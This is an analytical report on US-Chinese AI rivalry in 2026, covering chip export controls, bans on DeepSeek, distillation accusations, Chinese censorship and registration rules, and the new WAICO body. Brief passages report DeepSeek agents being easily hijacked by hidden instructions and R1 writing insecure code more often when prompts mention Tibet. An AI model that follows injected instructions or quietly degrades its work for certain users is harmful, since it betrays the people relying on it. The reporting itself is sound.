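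The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a license for chips that its American competitor in São Paulo can receive without one. The Bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions.

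The table shows how the two rules work together.

| Transaction | How officials treat it |
|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to a customer in China | License, decided case by case under the January conditions |
| Blackwell chips to a customer in China | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Either chip to a Chinese company's own site abroad | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Either chip to a foreign-owned data center that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | License, decided case by case |

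As a result, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for its Shanghai office than for its branch in Kuala Lumpur.

### Security and sales as reasons

The Bureau justifies the November rule on security grounds, saying that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The release also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written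 by BIS".

Officials gave mainly commercial reasons for the January policy. Trump said it would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's note. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The underlying strategic argument is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them and have less reason to help Huawei improve its own.

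These reasons do not prove Li's charge that governments stretch the idea of national security, because a powerful chip can have military uses whether or not its sale creates jobs. But the 25 percent fee makes the charge harder to answer, since Washington appears willing to accept a security risk in return for payment.

### The defense bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the Commerce Department. By October 2026, the House had passed its version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three measures on exports to China:

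- The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming where they are.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to match US limits on selling chipmaking machines.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to attach three export-control bills. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Washington Sun reported at about the same time that lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval. As of 5 December the bills are not law, and their wording could change.

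Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial, so the bill would change little for Chinese buyers at first. It would have more effect on the president, who allowed H200 exports by changing policy but could not do the same for Blackwell while a statute forbade it.

### China's limits on foreign chips

China has also discouraged its companies from buying American AI chips, mostly without published rules. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The agency cited fears that the chips could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors.

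That meeting was public, but most reports of what followed rely on unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance that new data centers with state funding should use only Chinese AI chips.

China's response to the H200 was mixed. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. Later in January, however, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of imports. The reports suggest that the Chinese government wanted to decide on purchases case by case, much as Washington was doing with sales.

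Unpublished guidance can change without notice, and companies that receive it have little reason to disclose it, so it is hard to establish what Chinese buyers are allowed to order in December 2026. Companies can challenge or plan around an American rule because it specifies the chip, the threshold and the deadline, but they can do neither when officials pass on guidance by telephone.

### China's controls on materials

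China's published export controls are on materials. It refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare-earth metals. Chipmakers use gallium in some kinds of chip, and their machines contain rare-earth magnets. China began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium in August 2023. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after the US Bureau of Industry and Security added new controls on chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips.

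On 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce announced much broader export rules for rare earths, requiring a license even for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The ministry said it would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. It cited national security, saying foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users. China was claiming control over foreign products because of what went into them, as Washington does with chips.

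The two governments agreed on a truce within weeks. According to *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, a November 2025 note from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China would suspend the October rules and issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. In return, the United States would suspend a rule that extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one. The law firm says the general licenses effectively remove controls that China had kept since 2023. However, China can still withdraw the licenses.

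Both sides set the truce to expire. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) set the US suspension to end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". China suspended its rare-earth rules until 10 November and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November. Without an extension, each measure comes back automatically. A chipmaker can therefore no longer safely rely on the 2025 terms to know what it can buy, and would need to check the ministry's current notices.

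### How much the US controls slow Chinese labs

The November rule is too recent to have had measurable effects, since existing data centers have until February to get a license. The most specific forecast comes from unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely.

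If Moonshot now releases a model about every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average would be six months. Moonshot would then be about three months further behind its rivals, if each release were as strong as it would have been on the current schedule.

The forecast describes the worst case. The rule allows licenses and does not cover smaller rentals, so Moonshot may keep some of its foreign capacity. Moonshot also has a reason to stress the damage, although admitting weakness could put off investors and customers.

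In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. They could identify only 10 to 20 percent of that performance worldwide, and Chinese owners have become more secretive. They also counted machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Beijing lab rents counts as Malaysian. The estimate is from early 2025, before the H200 policy, so the present ratio could be quite different.

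DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Qwen, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could devote far more of theirs to research. He said there was a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years.

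The controls have not stopped Chinese labs from producing open models that are only months behind the best closed ones. Nobody can observe how large that gap would be without the controls, and Chinese labs have also had smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips. The shortage probably sets them back months rather than years, and ending their access to rented chips could add a few more months.

### Whether controls help Chinese chipmakers

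Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the US controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but the controls do encourage Chinese chip development. A Chinese cloud company that cannot get Nvidia chips has to buy from Huawei, and its engineers then find and fix the faults in Huawei's software.

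Controls on chipmaking machines and memory have the opposite effect. Huawei may have more orders than it can fill because its manufacturers cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits and have trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Like Huang's estimate, his supported his own side of the argument, and Huawei has expanded since.

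The November rule also makes it harder to have chips made abroad. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless the designer can show otherwise, and the rule gives designers from countries that need a license fewer ways to do so. The risk of manufacturers unknowingly making restricted chips became clear in 2024, when TSMC found that a chip it had made for another Chinese company matched one inside a Huawei AI processor.

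China wanted its own chip industry before the controls on AI chips began in 2022, and had set up a large national fund for chipmakers in 2014. The controls have given those chipmakers more customers and more urgency, but have also limited what their factories can make. Selling H200s to China would reduce demand for Huawei's chips only if Beijing let companies buy as many as they wanted, and the reports from 2025 and January 2026 suggest that it did not.

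### How far "iron curtain" fits

The American chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm had stands at the Wuzhen expo, and an AMD processor for running AI agents won an award there, Global Times reported. A month earlier, Qualcomm and Huawei had agreed to share patents in computing, AI and networking. Processors for phones and most office computers fall below the thresholds for American export controls. Chen Jing of a Beijing think tank described the controls more mildly than Li, telling Global Times that they could raise costs and split supply chains.

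Li's phrase "iron curtain" fits the newest chips best. China cannot expect to buy Blackwell processors, and Congress may soon turn that policy into law. The phrase also fits the November rule's effect on third countries better than it fits the H200. A Malaysian or Brazilian data center may have to choose between Chinese customers and a reliable supply of American chips, the kind of division the phrase suggests.

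US officials can allow, charge for or block China's access to H200 chips and rented computing power. China has its own controls on gallium and rare earths, and it appears to have imposed controls on the American chips that Washington is willing to sell.

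## Barriers to models, online services and data

A chatbot's answers and a model's weights cross borders as ordinary network traffic, so governments that want to keep them out, or in, have to restrict the people and companies involved. They can forbid civil servants to use a product, require providers to register, or order network operators to block a site. In the United States these limits apply mainly to the government's own computers, while in China they apply to everyone who goes online.

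### The US order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. DHS did not publish the order until October. Global Times, citing an Energy Department notice of 27 October, dated the order to "just days before the summit", but DHS had issued it in July.

The order covers 102 agencies, including the Treasury, State and Justice departments. None had publicly disclosed using DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The order may therefore have removed little software, and it probably matters more to companies that hope to sell to the government. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers third-party products "developed using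 DeepSeek implementations". If a firm sold the Agriculture Department a search tool that runs on DeepSeek's weights in a Virginia data center, the department would have to remove it, even though none of the department's text would reach China.

The US federal ban on DeepSeek does not apply to private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. The rule behind such bans, published on GovInfo, limits them to federal systems and federal contractors.

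Most of DHS's reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to access private companies' systems, so a question a civil servant types into the app could reach Chinese intelligence. DHS also said the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

If an agency runs the weights on its own server, the argument about data does not apply, but the argument about vulnerabilities still might. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1, run from the downloadable weights, wrote insecure code in 19 percent of neutral programming tasks, and in 27 percent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. A US government test that September had also found DeepSeek's agents much easier to hijack with hidden instructions.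 An agency therefore has some reason to avoid the weights too, although a copy it has tested will not change afterwards, as a hosted service can.

An agency that wants to keep a product has 60 days after the order is issued to ask for an exception. If the 60 days began on 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

China's Foreign Ministry objected to the DeepSeek order on 20 October, when its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security", according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). The headline attributes the response to DeepSeek, but the company had not commented. Two weeks later at Wuzhen, Li Qiang used the same expression beside "digital iron curtain", which makes the DeepSeek order one of the most likely examples of what he had in mind.

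The Commerce Ministry went further and called the order discriminatory, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The law DHS used, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, does not single out Chinese companies, and the first order issued under it concerned Acronis, a Swiss software company. Under the law, a government council reviews evidence about a supplier and recommends action. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.

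The same act has been applied to an American company. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The case weakens the charge of discrimination against China. But the court read the act broadly, and Mao was complaining about broad readings of national security.

### DeepSeek bans elsewhere

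Other governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of its breakthrough in January 2025. Taiwan, Australia and the US states of Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from official devices. According to LexBlog, one state order also bars contractors from using DeepSeek on state equipment and bars everyone from using it over state-run wireless networks, so visitors to state offices can use it on their phones over mobile data but not over the office Wi-Fi.

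Few governments have applied restrictions beyond their own staff and equipment. Italy did so in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy because the company had not properly explained what it collected and where it stored this information. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads that February and let the app return in April. The regulator also found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including their prompts, to other firms without consent.

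Both regulators were enforcing privacy laws that apply to every company. Italy had taken similar action against ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI restored the service by changing how it informed users. That precedent makes it hard to call the Italian order an attack on Chinese technology.

Neither order covered the model weights. In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned public bodies against DeepSeek's apps and online services but explicitly exempted open models that run locally without contacting the company's servers.

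| Measure | Whom it affects | DeepSeek's hosted service | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies and federal contractors | Barred | Barred |
| Czech measures, July 2025 | Public bodies | Barred | Allowed if cut off from DeepSeek's servers |
| Italian order, January 2025 | Everyone in Italy | Barred | Not covered |
| South Korean suspension, February to April 2025 | New users of the app | No new downloads | Not covered |

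The Czech approach most closely matches the fear of data reaching China. The American order is broader than needed to address that fear, but it applies to far fewer people than the Italian order.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials also accuse Chinese labs of taking abilities from American models through distillation. In this method, a lab sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Distillation works especially well if the answers include the reasoning, because the weaker model then learns the steps as well as the result.

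Developers openly distill their own models. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. The US agencies that complain about Chinese labs accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to copying without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs and do not sell to China, so a lab in Beijing would have to use false accounts or middlemen to distill their models.

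The White House made the accusation in an April 2026 memo. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. He added that the campaigns can strip out safeguards. The administration planned to share intelligence with American companies and develop good defenses, according to NewKerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

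On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Three of them later sent speakers to the Wuzhen dialogue on open AI.

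According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim without the American companies' account records. The volume of distilled data alone is weak evidence of its importance. A few billion tokens would be far less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3, but labs use distilled answers in later training, where a small amount of good material can change a model substantially.

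In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had said in 2025 that it did not train R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though text from the web might have included some of their output. Anthropic's figures and DeepSeek's statement could both be true, and they suggest that "critical core" describes some of the six companies better than others.

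Chan reports that Chinese officials have dismissed the accusations. A stronger objection is that American labs trained on other people's books and articles, often without asking, so they are poorly placed to complain when others train on their work. The comparison with Meta's reported use of Qwen is weaker, because Alibaba's license for its open models allows that use.

The September advisory forbids nothing. In practice, American companies impose the restrictions by closing accounts, checking customers' identities and hiding the full reasoning behind an answer. These measures also hinder honest customers, since a researcher who wants to know why a model reached a conclusion may see only a summary of its reasoning.

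### American companies that do not serve China

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China. Chinese developers could still use its models through its API until July 2024, when the company began to block traffic from places it does not support. Alibaba and Zhipu quickly offered those developers free tokens to switch to their models.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own limits to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places where it does not offer its services, such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore cannot buy Claude, even if all its staff and servers are there. Anthropic said that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to support China's military or to train rival models by distillation. An executive told the Financial Times that the change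 would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic's rule restricts access based on who owns a customer rather than what the customer does. A game studio that wants help translating dialogue loses access along with a defense supplier, while someone using a false account may keep it. However, Anthropic can check ownership more easily than intentions.

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but people in Shanghai could not use it even if OpenAI allowed them to, because the Chinese authorities block it and have not licensed it. OpenAI's restriction matters more in Hong Kong, where the Great Firewall does not apply. People there can use Google and YouTube freely, but OpenAI does not include the city on its list of supported places either.

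### How the Great Firewall blocks a site

The Great Firewall works mainly on the links between Chinese networks and the rest of the world. When someone in Shanghai types the address of a blocked site, her computer queries the domain name system, the internet's directory, for the site's numerical address. The filter detects the query and sends back a false reply before the true one arrives.

Even if a user knows a site's numerical address, routers may drop everything she sends to it. Browsers also normally send the site's name unencrypted when they open an encrypted connection, so the filter can detect the name and send both computers forged messages that close the connection. Many people get around these blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which carries their traffic in an encrypted stream to a computer abroad, but the filter tries to detect these streams too. Companies can lease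 officially approved lines for their own business, while individuals who use unapproved VPNs risk a fine.

In *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021), Nguyen Phong Hoang and colleagues tested more than 500 million domain names over nine months and found that the directory filter blocked about 311,000. Their method did not count sites that only the other techniques block, and most of the names they tested were obscure, so the total is a weaker indication of how blocking affects daily life than the absence of Google, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia and ChatGPT.

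China's internet filter blocked Hugging Face in 2023. To download open-weight models, including those from Chinese labs, users in mainland China need a VPN, an unofficial mirror or ModelScope, Alibaba's domestic equivalent.

Chinese law requires the authorities to block unlawful information from abroad, including fraud, gambling, pornography and anything the state considers a threat to national unity or its political system. The government publishes no list of blocked sites, and their owners usually get no notice, explanation or chance to appeal. In 2016 the US Trade Representative listed the filtering as a trade barrier and reported that eight of the world's 25 busiest websites were blocked.

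### Registration and content rules for AI services

A foreign AI company that got past the filter would still need permission. Since August 2023, anyone offering the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The rules apply to both Chinese and foreign providers. If a service from abroad breaks them, the regulator can have it blocked. A company that uses a model only for its own staff, or a university that studies one, does not have to register.

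For the assessment, technical guidance from February 2024 requires the provider to collect at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those used in the test. A second set of at least 500 questions covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those tested. A provider therefore has to train its model to give answers about politics that the regulator will accept, because a model that refused to discuss politics would fail.

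Under the same guidance, providers building on another company's model were to choose one that was already registered. A Chinese start-up could therefore experiment privately with Meta's Llama but could not base a public chatbot on it unless someone had registered the model.

By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services. Chinese developers evidently comply and still produce strong models. The rules are harder for an American developer to accept, because it would have to train a model to repeat official positions that its staff and customers at home would find objectionable. Apple chose a local supplier, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that iPhones sold in China would use his company's AI.

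The rules also have defensible purposes, such as keeping models from helping with fraud or leaking personal data. Other governments are regulating chatbots for similar reasons. The objection is to the political content of the tests and the protection they give Chinese companies from some of their strongest competitors.

### Data that leaves China

China reviews some data before it leaves the country. Since March 2024, an ordinary company has needed a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration if it sends abroad the personal information of more than a million people, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000, in one calendar year. It also needs an assessment to send abroad any amount of "important data", a category that officials define sector by sector. Smaller transfers of personal information need a standard contract or a certificate, except for the smallest, which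 need neither.

Medical records count as sensitive, so a Shanghai hospital that wants an American lab to train a diagnostic model on 12,000 patients' records must apply for an assessment. With 8,000 patients, it could instead sign the standard contract and file it with the regulator. Routine transfers, such as those for hotel bookings and online purchases, are exempt.

Officials look at why the company needs to send the data, how it will protect them, and what laws and security conditions apply in the receiving country. DHS likewise asked what the Chinese government could do with DeepSeek's data. In its protest against the DeepSeek order, China's Commerce Ministry cited the country's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law as evidence that China takes privacy seriously. China also uses those laws to keep data from leaving the country.

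The United States has a comparable rule. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has banned or restricted deals that give Chinese companies bulk data on Americans, and for health records the threshold is also 10,000 people. The American rule applies to a short list of countries, while the Chinese rule applies to every destination but also covers far more kinds of ordinary business. The main critics of the Chinese rule are foreign companies, which say they cannot always tell in advance which of their data an official will call important.

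### The draft controls on exporting AI

On 16 October 2026, less than three weeks before Li promised to share knowledge, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Their draft would add 40 entries to China's catalog of controlled technologies, including 12 on solar power and five on biomedicine as well as the 23 on AI. It would prohibit the export of 14 of these technologies and restrict the other 26, which exporters could send abroad only with a license, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

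In August 2020 the ministries added personalized recommendation technology to the catalog, which gave Beijing a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's American business along with its algorithm.

The new prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, as well as AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Few foreign governments would expect to buy these. The restrictions matter more for ordinary trade because they cover a wider range of technology, including models, agents and computing clusters.

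The draft would require companies to get a license to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign government that distrusts servers in China would want a copy in its own data center, but the draft makes that copy harder to export than the online service.

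The ministries would exempt technology that is already public through an open release or a scientific paper, so nobody would need permission to pass on a Qwen model that Alibaba has already published. They would also offer a simplified license for open-source exports of restricted technology. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that it wanted to prevent misuse.

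The next Qwen model, however, will not be public until Alibaba uploads it. If it contains restricted technology, the upload could count as an export, and Alibaba would need a license first. The ordinary procedure gives officials 30 working days to review an application and 15 more to issue the license once the parties have signed a contract. An open release has no contract and no known recipient, so officials will need a different procedure, and labs that time their releases against rivals will want an answer within days. Licensing could also give the state a chance to check a dangerous model before it spreads, and the reported Wuzhen proposals do not provide for such a check.

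The United States tried something similar in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

Chinese officials presented the draft as routine. The ministry said it was not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), officials and experts described it as protecting core technologies while China remained open. Both points are plausible, since the catalog does need updating as Chinese technology improves. The draft still rests on the same reasoning as Washington's controls, that some AI is too important to national security to export freely.

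No final catalog appears to have been published by 5 December 2026. But according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out. Registration is not a license, but it lets officials see who is exporting what while they decide which exports to restrict.

### The charge of inconsistency

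China's government decides which foreign sites the country's more than 1.1 billion internet users may open. No government that Li might have been criticizing restricts Chinese technology to a comparable degree. Americans can install DeepSeek, but people in China cannot install ChatGPT without evading both the government's filter and OpenAI's own restrictions. China has no public list of blocked sites that users could challenge.

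Trade is also uneven. Alibaba sells its models in dozens of countries under local law, and Microsoft and Amazon offer Chinese models to their own customers. An American lab that wants to serve Chinese consumers must submit its model's answers about politics for approval. Chinese companies have benefited for years from a home market without Google or Facebook and from open markets abroad. On this view, Li was asking other countries to keep their markets open to China while his government kept its own closed, and the phrase "digital iron curtain" describes Chinese policy better than the policies he criticized.

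Chinese officials usually answer that cyber sovereignty means a foreign company has to obey local law or stay out. Microsoft's search engine Bing operates in China because Microsoft censors its results there. Google stopped censoring its results in 2010 and left. Officials also say that filtering protects the public from fraud, terrorism and disorder, and that open societies block content too. The European Union, for instance, banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022 and required internet providers to block their sites.

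The answer has some force, since nearly every state blocks something and most people would not want foreign companies exempt from local law. But the EU named the broadcasters in a published regulation, and RT's French branch could challenge the ban in court, though it lost. The owners of most sites blocked by the Great Firewall have no such decision to contest. Public security is also a much weaker explanation for blocking Wikipedia than for blocking a fraud site.

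The sovereignty argument also weakens Li's case because it justifies other countries' restrictions on foreign technology. If China may decide what a billion people can read, the United States may decide what software its Agriculture Department buys, Italy may enforce its privacy law, and Australia may choose the apps on its officials' phones. These are all smaller uses of the same power. Chinese officials who defend the Great Firewall on this ground cannot consistently call the DeepSeek order illegitimate merely because it restricts foreign technology.

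They could reply that sovereignty has to be exercised fairly, under rules that treat all suppliers alike. China's AI rules do apply to domestic companies, whereas DHS named one Chinese firm. But in May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration announced that products from the American chipmaker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It gave almost no details of the risk. Like DHS, it singled out one foreign company on national security grounds and limited what important institutions could buy, so its decision was open to the same complaint of discrimination as the DeepSeek order.

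A more defensible standard would be whether a measure goes further than its stated reason requires. The American order does if it makes an agency remove weights that have passed a security test and run on a machine with no outside connection. Chinese officials could fairly object to that, but China's block on Hugging Face would do no better by the same standard.

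## China's new AI organization and who has joined

On 6 November 2026, three days after Li Qiang's speech, the standing committee of China's legislature decided to ratify the agreement that creates the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is separate from the World Internet Conference, and its members are states. It comes out of the same diplomacy as the Wuzhen speech, but it is an organization that other governments can formally join.

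### From the 2023 initiative to Shanghai

Little of what Li said about openness at Wuzhen was new. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, and China (2025) later submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology. The initiative calls on countries to share AI knowledge and make AI technology open source, and it opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi's announcement. The timing was probably a coincidence, but the initiative's objections clearly covered such measures.

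*China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) came next, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and calls AI an "international public good". Li proposed the new organization at the same conference, and Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November in Gyeongju, South Korea. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations for the organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

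Governments signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Xi opened that year's World AI Conference the next day. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (李, 2026) reports that he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Li used nearly the same words at Wuzhen and added the reference to an iron curtain. Xi spoke a week before the US government issued its order against DeepSeek, so the order cannot have prompted the complaint, though it may have strengthened it.

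Xi's promises were easier to check than Li's. Xi said China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would also let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system, and set up AI application centers with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

The training offer of 1,000 places a year is small for its audience. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so an even split would give each country seven or eight places a year. That could significantly help a small weather service or regulator, but it would not train enough engineers to build a national AI industry.

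China also issued two action plans at the conference. One, on cooperation and development, covers eight areas, including data, computing power, talent and technical standards, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). It proposes "cross-border data spaces", controlled arrangements for using data from another country, in selected sectors. China would have to reconcile these with its own limits on data exports. The other plan deals with ethics and with sorting AI risks by type and severity.

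The conference's chair also published a statement. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the state broadcaster CCTV that the statement's new element was a call for an emergency response system for AI. A chair's statement comes from the host, and other delegations do not sign it, so it is weak evidence of what they agreed to.

### What the agreement lets WAICO do

The founding agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO aims to promote cooperation on AI and keep the technology beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists three main functions: harmonizing technical standards,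 making systems work together and supporting open source.

Standards can determine which companies sell in which countries. If Laos and Tanzania accept the same safety test for medical AI, a developer can pass it once and sell in both. But if the test is designed around data formats that Chinese hospitals already use, Chinese suppliers will pass it at little cost, while a Brazilian or French competitor may have to rebuild its product.

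WAICO will first focus on training, joint research and technical cooperation for developing countries, according to a Xinhua report three days after the signing. It is also to match countries that need a technology with those that can supply it, encourage shared open-source projects and support the UN's work on AI. The Wuzhen proposals partly overlap with these plans and have no institution to carry them out. WAICO could fill that role, although neither the conference nor the Chinese government has announced such a link.

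According to the same dispatch, WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation whose members may still work with third parties, and joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints" (不必要的约束和限制) on their own AI development. These terms make it easy to join. Kazakhstan, one of the founders, does not have to choose between membership and the $2 billion deal for Nvidia chips it announced in November 2025.

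The same assurance protects China. Nothing in the official descriptions lets other members require China to share computing power, license a technology or withhold the weights of a dangerous model. By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed in September 2024, obliges its parties to protect human rights when public authorities use AI and to offer remedies to people whose rights AI systems violate. WAICO's members have agreed to set up an organization, and any duties would have to come from its later decisions.

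How WAICO makes decisions and who funds it are therefore important. Xinhua mentions provisions on structure, decision-making and membership, but neither its dispatch nor the ministry's readout gives the voting rule, the budget or the members' dues. China's earlier venture, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, published these details in its founding articles. The bank has $100 billion in authorized capital, and China holds more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. China may accept one vote in WAICO, like every other member, but it would still have considerable influence if it provided most of the money, the building and the staff.

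### Members and ratifications

On 16 July, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Reports outside the Chinese press confirm the number, including *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), which calls the agreement a treaty. Ten of the signatories are African, and others include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba and Serbia.

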